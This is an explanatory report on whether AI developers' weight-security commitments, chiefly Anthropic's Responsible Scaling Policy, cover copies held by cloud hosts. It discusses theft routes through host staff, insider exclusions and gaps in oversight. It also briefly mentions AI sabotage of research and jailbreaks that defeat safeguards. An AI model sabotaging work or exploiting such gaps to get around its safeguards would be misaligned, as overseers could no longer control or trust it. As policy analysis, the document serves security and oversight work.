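# Whether AI developers' safety-framework security commitments bind their cloud hosts

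## What a developer promises and what a cloud host controls

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections the developer will have in place by the time a model has those abilities. Almost every framework includes a promise to protect the model from theft. But Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI sells through Microsoft and Amazon. Working copies of many of these models therefore sit on another company's computers, in its buildings and within reach of its staff. Whether the developer's promise covers those copies, and whether it puts any duty on the cloud host (the company that owns or operates the computers), depends on the wording of each framework,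 on contracts that outsiders mostly cannot read, and on a few recent laws.

### Model weights and why theft matters

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and their final values hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Much of the later work on protecting model weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It argues, largely on economic grounds, that the weights deserve more concern than a developer's other secrets. Producing them takes data, clever methods and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of this, but still needs computing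 power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and knowledge of the model's internal layout, which the structure of the weights may reveal. These are 2024 prices, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

Theft also removes most of the safeguards. A developer that serves a model from machines it controls can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and close abusive accounts. Someone with a private copy immediately escapes the monitoring and account bans, and can retrain the copy until it stops refusing. The developer can't get the file back. By 2024 RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

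The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which helps the defender because it is hard to move that much data out of a building unnoticed. Design ideas are much harder to protect. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), observes that some can leak in a short conversation.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and then graded defences by the strongest attacker they should stop. The result is a scale of five security levels:

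- SL1 should stop amateurs and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

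RAND's scale also covers a developer's suppliers. At SL1, renting from a cloud helps, since RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections just by using modern providers. At SL2, the developer should review its vendors' security. By SL3, the benchmark includes supply-chain security commensurate with the organisation's own, so a developer that claims SL3 in RAND's sense must also address its suppliers' security. However, RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a developer can use the label without adopting every measure listed under it. Work on turning the top level into firm requirements for data centres is recent, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first version.

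### Safety frameworks and the 2024 pledge

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models as they improve. When one approaches the threshold, the developer must secure the weights more tightly and put stronger limits on what users can get out of the model. If it can't, most frameworks call for it to withhold the model or stop developing it.

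By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all but the South Korean company Naver addressed the security of model weights. All twelve also said how their policies could be changed later, which affects how much anyone should rely on a given sentence in them.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and would each publish a safety framework. The pledge turned a habit of a few companies into something closer to an industry norm. The signers included the largest cloud hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and their best-known tenants, Anthropic and OpenAI. All five signed as developers, however. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, covers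 what each signer will do with "their frontier AI models and systems" and includes no commitment about models that a signer stores or runs for somebody else.

The security clause also limits which weights it covers. The signers affirmed that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". "Unreleased" could mean weights that the developer has never made public, which would include nearly every commercial model. It could also mean weights of models not yet on sale, which would exclude any model already offered through Amazon. The broader reading seems more natural, since a developer keeps guarding its weights after launch. Either way, the pledge is voluntary, and the signers reserved the right to change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly.

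### Who controls what on rented machines

A developer that rents computers from a cloud host shares control of them with the host. The host owns or leases the building, decides who can enter, and installs, repairs and scraps the servers. Its engineers hold the administrator accounts, which let them create, pause and move rented machines, and the host alone hires, vets and dismisses those engineers. The developer controls its own account with the host, so it decides which of its employees can log in. It also chooses the software that runs on the machines it rents, and may hold the encryption keys needed to read stored files.

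Encryption protects a model's weights from someone who steals a disk, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so any service that runs the model needs to be able to use the key. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to AI models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's documentation, a customer who adapts a model on Bedrock may encrypt the result with its own key, but AWS then requires a grant that lets Bedrock use that key. Bedrock can therefore still decrypt the model, even though the customer has some control over the key.

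Several of the attack routes on RAND's list could run through a host: direct physical access to the machines, bribery of staff, vendors with access to information, and additional copies under weaker protection. A hosted copy is not necessarily less safe, since a large cloud company may well guard a data centre better than a young AI developer could. But hosting adds a second group of people who might reach the weights, whom the developer did not hire and cannot dismiss. Whether they count as the developer's own "insiders" is disputed.

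Developers and cloud hosts divide control differently from product to product, even for the same model. AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* explains to prospective customers that Amazon operates all of Bedrock. Amazon keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developer cannot enter. This reassures customers that Anthropic, for example, will not read their prompts, but it also seems to mean that Anthropic cannot log in to check on its own weights. AWS also advertises "zero operator access" on Bedrock, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* uses that phrase to describe how Amazon treats customers' inputs and outputs, so a developer could not safely read it as a promise about weights.

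Microsoft's cloud, Azure, divides responsibility differently. In one version of Claude on Microsoft Foundry, the company's catalogue of AI models, Microsoft supplies the infrastructure and Anthropic operates the service that runs on it. Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Bedrock's Claude offering despite the similar name, leaves even less to the host. AWS handles logins, access permissions and billing, while the models run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* adds that the data is processed outside Amazon's boundary. Anthropic could manage this infrastructure without owning it, so it may still be renting it from another company.

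### Who hosted whose models in late 2026

Claude is the most widely distributed of the leading models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) names AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as its cloud partners. That month, AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock and on Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show that the model joined Google's catalogue on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* confirms that the computing happens on Google's cloud.

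Azure is unusual in hosting only some of the Claude models available through Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists seven models that customers can run on Azure infrastructure, all from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. Microsoft's catalogue also includes the Fable and Mythos models, but Anthropic runs those on its own infrastructure, so a customer who buys Fable 5.2 through Microsoft is not using a copy on Azure. This may change, because Anthropic writes in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it aims to bring the Azure-hosted and Anthropic-hosted versions level over time.

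OpenAI expanded beyond Microsoft's cloud more recently. Until April 2026, developers had to go through Azure for most OpenAI services. OpenAI and Microsoft then revised their partnership, and a day later Amazon and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models were coming to Bedrock, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). The Next Web reported that, under the revised terms, OpenAI must still ship on Azure first in most circumstances, and that Microsoft, which also hosts the models, keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed both clouds as outlets. Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a limited release on Foundry, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives 8 September as the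 date of general release there.

Google serves its Gemini models from its own cloud, so it mostly has no outside host. Google Cloud lists Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, on the same platform as Claude.

| Model | Customers reach it through | Where it runs | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud; Amazon operates the service | September 2026 | AWS |
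| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Platform on AWS | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages | September 2026 | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Google Cloud | Google's cloud | 1 September 2026 | Google Cloud |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and four older models | Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's cloud, or Anthropic's infrastructure if the customer prefers; Anthropic operates both | November 2026 | Anthropic |
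| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's infrastructure | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's cloud | September 2026 | Microsoft |
| GPT-6 Astra | Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud | 8 September 2026 | AWS |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google Cloud | Google's own cloud | Late 2026 | Google Cloud |

The table shows only where customers can buy access. Developers also rent machines to train models and to run their own apps, and copies of the weights are on those machines too.

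### What could bind a host

A company cannot create duties for another company by publishing a document. When Anthropic or OpenAI promises to protect model weights, the promise binds at most the company that made it. It may not firmly bind even that company, because each developer can rewrite its own framework.

A host could take on a security duty through its contract with the developer, but the weight-security terms of these contracts are rarely public. Hosts evidently accept some conditions from developers. AWS describes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", one of a group of Claude models with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers buy them. Anthropic says the new controls it is building around those rules should work the same way through a cloud partner as they do directly. These rules concern customers' data and conduct, so they are not evidence that a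 similar clause exists for weights.

Legislation could also impose the duty. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves open whether the host has any obligation. A host could also make its own promise. Microsoft has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it traces to the 2024 pledge, but the framework centres on the models that Microsoft itself develops and deploys.

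Three questions apply to each of these promises. Does it cover copies that a host holds (coverage)? Does it require the developer to write matching duties into the host's contract (flow-down)? What can the developer, a regulator or anyone else do when the host falls short (enforcement)?

Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, has published a commitment to "protect the weights of our most capable models against criminal groups and malicious insiders." It sends a copy of its most capable model to Northgate, a cloud host, which runs it for paying customers. A Northgate technician with an administrator account copies the weights and sells them.

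Larkspur's sentence doesn't specify a location, so on a plain reading it covers Northgate's copy. If Larkspur had added "on our systems", it could argue that the theft happened elsewhere. The word "insiders" is less clear. The technician had legitimate access to Northgate's machines but none to Larkspur's, so Larkspur might say it never meant that kind of insider.

Whether Larkspur's security promise flows down to Northgate depends on their contract. If the contract requires only "reasonable security", Northgate might meet that standard while letting a single technician work alone. Larkspur would then have broken its public promise without Northgate breaching the contract. Northgate would be in breach if the contract required two people to approve any access to the weights. Larkspur could also sign a contract stricter than its public promise, in which case anyone who judged the protection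 by the framework would underrate it.

Larkspur can enforce its contract with Northgate through whatever remedies it negotiated, but only if it learns that Northgate has broken their contract, and it may not learn this without a right to see Northgate's access logs. A regulator would need a statute that covers Northgate, or one that holds Larkspur to its own framework. A member of the public who relied on Larkspur's commitment has no contract with either company.

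## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), between September 2023 and July 2026. The version in force for most of 2025 had a sentence about copies of Claude that run on a partner's machines. Anthropic dropped that sentence when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and whether the commitment still applies depends on a vaguer phrase about keeping existing protections.

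Until the rewrite, the policy set requirements by AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level had a Deployment Standard to guard against misuse by users and a Security Standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. ASL-2 was the baseline. A model moved up to ASL-3 once Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 Security Standard also applied to any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI also credits frameworks of this kind with shaping laws in California, New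 York and the European Union.

### The early versions

The first version, from September 2023, set out specific technical and operational safeguards. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with outcomes it had to achieve, according to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). This affects copies of a model on a cloud host, because a developer can copy a list of controls into a supplier's contract but has to argue separately for each environment that it achieves the required outcome.

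The log does not record whether the 2023 text covered partners or cloud providers, or when the sentence on partners' environments was added. That sentence probably dates from version 2.0 or earlier, because the log's March and May 2025 entries list only narrow changes to other parts of the policy.

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published seventeen security controls that it planned for ASL-3, and labelled the plans non-binding. One control was to set internal standards for Anthropic's cloud environments, audit them regularly and fix any gaps. This guards against mistakes in Anthropic's own settings, such as a storage folder left open to the internet, but does little about risks from a host's technicians or buildings.

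### The third-party environments clause

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and show this by meeting four criteria. The first three were a threat model (an account of who might attack and how), alignment with established security frameworks, and plans for audits. The fourth, headed "Third-party environments", required Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even those in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". The same sentence appears in the Deployment Standard, where it concerns misuse.

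The phrase "all relevant models" mostly settles the question of coverage, since it makes no exception for Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The clause mentions only models "deployed" with a partner, which leaves a small gap because a host may also hold copies for training or backup. But the standard as a whole protected a model's weights and did not limit that protection to a particular place.

"Document how" is harder to interpret. Reading the document as evidence that Anthropic is meeting a duty that already covers hosted copies fits the wording better than reading the phrase as a duty only to write a document. Anthropic had to document how its models *will meet* the criteria, and a document showing that Amazon's copies failed them would not do that. The clause was also part of the test for whether Anthropic was highly protected, and a thief needs only one copy, whoever hosts it. On the weaker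 reading, Anthropic could comply by producing a file on each partner, however weak the partner's security.

Even the stronger reading lets Anthropic choose how to comply. The clause did not require a contract term, a right to inspect the host's data centres, access to its logs, or notice of a breach. Anthropic could perhaps have satisfied it by studying the security certificates that a host shows to every large customer. The audit criterion came closer to requiring inspection, since it called for independent validation of the threat model, sample checks on whether controls work, and tests by expert attackers. Because it was one of the "criteria above", Anthropic arguably had to explain how audits would work at a host. But the criterion called for audits of "the security program", which most naturally means Anthropic's own.

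The baseline ASL-2 standard was more direct about suppliers. It required regular reviews of vendors' and suppliers' security but didn't specify which standards those companies should meet. Anthropic built its ASL-3 controls on top of the ASL-2 ones, so these reviews presumably continued. A review is weaker than flow-down because Anthropic can find a weakness at a host without having the right to make the host fix it.

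Anthropic put its documentation in a Safeguards Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They decided whether Anthropic had met the standard and had to revisit the decision at least once a year. The report also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, and the public got a summary. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive. If an employee asked whether "document how" required a contract term, one of them would decide, even though their own compliance was in question.

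### Attackers in scope and the insider footnote

The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what these groups could already do. This looks similar to RAND's SL3, except in its treatment of insiders. Corporate espionage is an awkward category for hosted weights because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models.

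In footnote 11, Anthropic narrowed the category of employees, promising robust controls against "basic" insiders and putting "sophisticated" ones out of scope. The distinction depends entirely on access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has neither. A skilled hacker in the marketing department who lacks both is therefore a basic insider.

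The exclusion was new. Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. In the same month, it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3.

In its log, Anthropic defended the change. It was worried about a weapons scenario in which large numbers of people have access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompting technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. The other scenario that triggers ASL-3 is automated research, where the main danger is sabotage by the AI system itself and theft is generally not involved.

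The argument about jailbreaks is weaker than it looks, because a single stolen copy posted online would also give many people a model without safeguards. The argument about numbers may hold for Anthropic's own staff, but it doesn't obviously extend to a host. The people who can log in to a host's servers work for another company, and Anthropic may not know how many there are.

A central disagreement in the dispute of November 2025 was whether a host's staff count as insiders under the footnote. The answer would decide the case of Northgate's technician, who had administrator access to the machines that ran Larkspur's model. If the technician is an insider, that access makes the theft "sophisticated" and the standard doesn't cover it. Otherwise, Larkspur can't rely on the footnote as an excuse.

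### Contract review and the consequences of falling short

The closest Version 2.2 came to a flow-down requirement was the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic specified that this meant deployment partnerships, so the duty covered deals with cloud hosts. Anthropic could use the review to insist on security terms before signing. But a contract can be consistent with a policy simply by not contradicting it, so the officer could approve a deal with no term on weight security, provided that Anthropic had some other basis for claiming that the host was secure.

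Under the policy, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide at once, the company would first adopt interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was adequate, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher steps.

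Anthropic seems to have written these steps for its own systems, and they are hard to apply to a host. For example, Anthropic cannot enter the Bedrock account that holds its models, so it would apparently need Amazon's help to delete a copy there. A strict reading could also require Anthropic to stop training its next model everywhere because one host's security was weak. Anthropic had a strong incentive to read the clause leniently, because the penalty was so large and it could settle ambiguities itself.

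The other checks were mostly internal. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year an outside reviewer would assess whether Anthropic had followed the main procedures, but the review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that a document about partners existed without judging whether the partners were secure. Self-policing did lead Anthropic to disclose several small lapses under the first version in October 2024, including a round of model evaluations that finished three days late. But the policy gave Anthropic no power over a host and gave no one outside the company a way to enforce the clause.

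### What Anthropic disclosed about hosts in May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which it published with Claude Opus 4, is more concrete. A table matches each criterion of the Security Standard to the measures Anthropic relied on. The entry for third-party environments is that partners "must implement equivalent security controls", with nine examples that include audit logs, penetration tests (in which hired attackers look for weaknesses), separation of systems, approval of access for model deployments, and protection against insider threats.

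This is the nearest thing to flow-down in any of Anthropic's policy documents on ASL-3. "Must" implies a requirement, which would naturally go in a contract, but the report does not mention a contract or explain who checks the controls and what happens if a partner lacks a required control. The nine examples are fairly ordinary for a large cloud company, so Anthropic may instead have compared its needs with what Amazon and Google already did and found a match. In that case, "must" describes a condition for choosing a partner, and the partner might be free to change its practices later.

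The mention of insider threats means Anthropic expected partners to guard against their own staff in some way, but it doesn't establish how far this protection had to go. If "equivalent" means equivalent to Anthropic's own standard, a partner might also have been free to exclude from this protection anyone with access to the machines that process the weights.

Two of Anthropic's own measures have no clear counterpart in the partners' list. The first is a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a slow enough limit would give Anthropic time to notice a theft in progress. Anthropic called its version preliminary and the control more experimental than the others, so a host was unlikely to have had one already. The second is two-party control, which requires an employee who wants access to the weights to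 use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically. Partners needed "access approval controls for model deployments", which might mean the same thing or only govern who can put a new model into service. The list gives only examples, so Anthropic could have required both measures privately.

In the report, Anthropic considered six ways an attacker might obtain the weights. One is a supply-chain attack, including on cloud infrastructure providers, and another is the compromise of servers and services in the cloud. Anthropic therefore recognised that an outsider might reach Claude through a host. None of the six explicitly covers theft by the host's own staff, although "privilege escalation", in which someone with limited legitimate access obtains more, could include it. The discussion of physical attacks covers break-ins at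 offices and coercion of employees but does not mention data centres.

Anthropic gave more detail about how partners' environments differed in their protections against misuse. Its classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers, were consistent across environments. Its later monitoring of conversations also ran everywhere, but with "some technical implementation differences". It made no comparable statement about where weight security differed between hosts.

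Anthropic expected its first attempt at ASL-3 to be imperfect, and its list of further work included reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its own controls. After a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, it set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Those requirements concern what a model might do when a partner runs it and have no direct bearing on weights at a cloud host, but they make it harder to argue that Anthropic could never impose conditions on its hosts.

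### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safety while others carry on with weaker protections, the careless developers set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declined to commit to following the recommendations on its own.

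This is a substantial retreat from the earlier promise that GovAI describes, under which Anthropic would pause if its own protections were inadequate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, since Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

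By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no clause on third-party environments in its main text, appendices or change log. The change log describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post for the details. Anthropic's policy page offers a marked-up comparison for each of the next three revisions but not for 3.0, so finding exactly what Anthropic removed requires comparing version 3.0 with the version before it.

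| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in a partner's environment | Anthropic must document how they will meet the ASL-3 standard | No clause |
| Security of suppliers | Regular reviews, under ASL-2 | No clause |
| Contracts with deployment partners | Responsible Scaling Officer reviews them for consistency with the policy | Same |
| Weight security for models at the first weapons threshold | Highly protected against most attackers | "Maintain or improve" ASL-3 protections |
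| If security falls short | Interim measures, then deletion of the weights; pause in training comparable models | Report noteworthy changes and deviations |

Under version 3.4 the officer still reviews contracts, but has fewer standards to review them against. Under version 2.2 the officer could ask whether a deal with Microsoft would let Anthropic show that the hosted copies met the ASL-3 criteria. Version 3.4 has neither those criteria nor a clause that applies them to partners.

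The third-party clause was an item on one of Anthropic's old lists of security controls, and it was probably dropped along with the list. In an appendix on safety levels, Anthropic writes that it had found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make. The collective action problem doesn't explain the clause's removal, because Anthropic can protect a copy of Claude on Google's servers whatever OpenAI does, and it kept its existing ASL-3 protections among the things it would do regardless of competitors.

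### Whether "maintain or improve" preserves the clause

For models that could help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". It mentions its classifiers, its access controls for trusted users, its tests of the safeguards and "a number of noteworthy security controls". It adds that the specifics may change, but that it will keep measures at least as robust.

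The clause arguably survives inside this promise. The words "ASL-3 protections" link to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, and the report Anthropic published with it included equivalent controls at third-party partners. If partners had to have those controls in 2025, and Anthropic now has to keep its protections at least as robust, it cannot let a host abandon them. The new policy also contains no exception for hosted copies. Anthropic would struggle to argue that it had maintained its protections if the weights had become easier to steal from Amazon.

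However, Anthropic could stop documenting how each host meets the standard and still maintain all its protections. The promise also seems to apply to the protections as a set, so a developer that tightened its own systems while accepting a somewhat weaker host could claim that its measures were as robust overall. The old clause specifically required an account of the partner's environment.

In a footnote that further weakens the promise, Anthropic writes that the table column containing it only summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and from "associated artifacts", and should not be read as adding any. One such document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of safety goals. There Anthropic writes that it plans to maintain or improve the protections and that it can and will maintain their rigour, but it only "hopes and expects" that they will remain sufficient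 to keep the weights highly protected against most attackers. That level of protection was a condition for deploying the model in 2025 but is now closer to a forecast.

Anthropic's commitments probably still cover hosted copies to some extent, because the protections it promised to maintain included controls at partners. But Anthropic no longer has a specific duty to document how each partner's environment meets the standard.

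### Risk Reports

Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the risks of all publicly deployed models and some internal ones as of a given date. For each model, Anthropic has to describe the protections in place, including security, and discuss how well they work. A model on Bedrock or Google Cloud is publicly deployed, so its security is within the report's scope, but Anthropic doesn't have to discuss each host separately.

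These reports could nevertheless restore some of what the clause used to provide. When a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with that description or track and report noteworthy changes. Suppose a report stated that every host requires two people to approve access to the weights, and Microsoft then dropped the requirement. Anthropic would have to disclose the change if it was noteworthy, generally in the next report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that a lasting change does not significantly raise the risk. This mechanism is weaker if Anthropic writes little about hosts or describes their protections vaguely, because a vague description still fits after many changes in practice.

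Anthropic can also redact the relevant passages. Its listed reasons for redaction include "contractual obligations with third parties", and the policy's introduction mentions details about organisations Anthropic works with as an example of what it may withhold. A confidentiality term in a hosting contract could therefore keep the host's security duties out of the public report. This would be normal commercial practice, and there are good reasons not to publish details of a data centre's defences. But a reader who finds nothing about a host cannot tell whether it has no duties or the contract keeps them secret.

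At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of each redaction. An outside reviewer would receive a version with very few redactions, although Anthropic could still withhold material to comply with legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights. Outside review is required only if a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. After the August 2026 report, the Trust had not requested a review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

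Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, had an appendix of about two pages on model weight security, with an overview and a list of notable controls. Anthropic redacted the entire preceding appendix, but there is no sign that it concerned cloud hosts.

The second report, published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. The ai.rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report discloses an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. The Next Web describes an incident that Anthropic redacted. Claude, which had read the account, judged it important and thought Anthropic could publish it in some form.

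Mowshowitz, a sceptic, credited Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. This is evidence that Risk Reports can bring out failures a company would rather hide. They can only cover failures the company has noticed, though, and Anthropic took months to notice the classifier gap, which was in safeguards it runs itself. A fault inside a host's systems could be harder still to spot.

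### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's plans for stronger security are in the Roadmap, which the company can revise without changing the policy. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals that it will grade itself on, and "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to weaken goals just because it failed to reach them.

Anthropic's main security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across many areas by 1 July 2027, to harden its "internal systems" against theft and sabotage. On 19 October 2026 it added goals on the physical security of data centres and on platform security. It said these areas matter more as it builds its own data centres and makes more use of bare-metal deployments, in which software runs directly on a physical machine rather than in a virtual machine.

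The new goals fill a gap in the May 2025 report, which dealt with the physical security of offices. But their stated purpose is to protect facilities Anthropic is building for itself, and the Roadmap names no cloud host. Anthropic is building its own data centres in Texas and New York with another company, the infrastructure provider Fluidstack, as part of a $50 billion investment. If Fluidstack's staff have access to the machines, the questions about coverage and flow-down apply to those sites too.

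Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a machine's memory while the processor works on it, so whoever operates the machine cannot easily read it. If it worked for a full-size model, a host could run Claude without its administrators being able to copy usable weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a study of whether the company could adopt confidential computing throughout research and development as one of seven candidate projects in February 2026. By April, Anthropic had chosen two others.

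The first was a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the matching physical controls. The second project checks that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, and Anthropic has a working prototype on its production systems. This would help to detect whether someone had secretly altered or replaced Claude, but it wouldn't detect the theft of weights, because a thief can copy them without changing the originals.

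### Hosts that are also rivals

One of the current policy's recommendations for the industry could also affect hosts. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic would calibrate this security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime", so companies inside the regime would not have to guard their weights against one another.

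Amazon, Google and Microsoft would presumably belong to any such regime, since all three develop advanced models. Anthropic could then stop treating Google as a potential thief of the weights stored on Google's servers. This reasoning has some force, because a model that moves between companies that have to meet the same safety requirements may not become much more dangerous, even if the theft harms its original developer.

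But this deals only with theft by the company itself. A technician who copies the weights for a criminal group is not acting under the regime, and a foreign intelligence service could still break in through a host that follows every rule. Anthropic recommends that, at the same threshold, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. These insiders include the people whom footnote 11 put out of scope in 2025, at least those within the developer. Anthropic gives employees and contractors, up to the chief executive, as examples, but does not mention the staff of a cloud host.

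## The 2025 dispute over whether Anthropic was keeping its promise

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a partnership that would bring Claude to Microsoft's cloud. That day Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He argued that Anthropic had promised to protect Claude's weights even from the companies that host them, and that it probably couldn't. Two Anthropic employees replied, and their answers show how they read version 2.2 of the policy, which was then in force.

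### Earlier criticism of the insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those with access to systems that process model weights, from its ASL-3 Security Standard. On 22 May it announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. The next day Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that the company could meet it.

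Greenblatt's main worry was that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many people the exclusion covered, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights. If the phrase includes all work with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. It could also weaken protection against attackers who were still in scope, because criminal groups often break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access.

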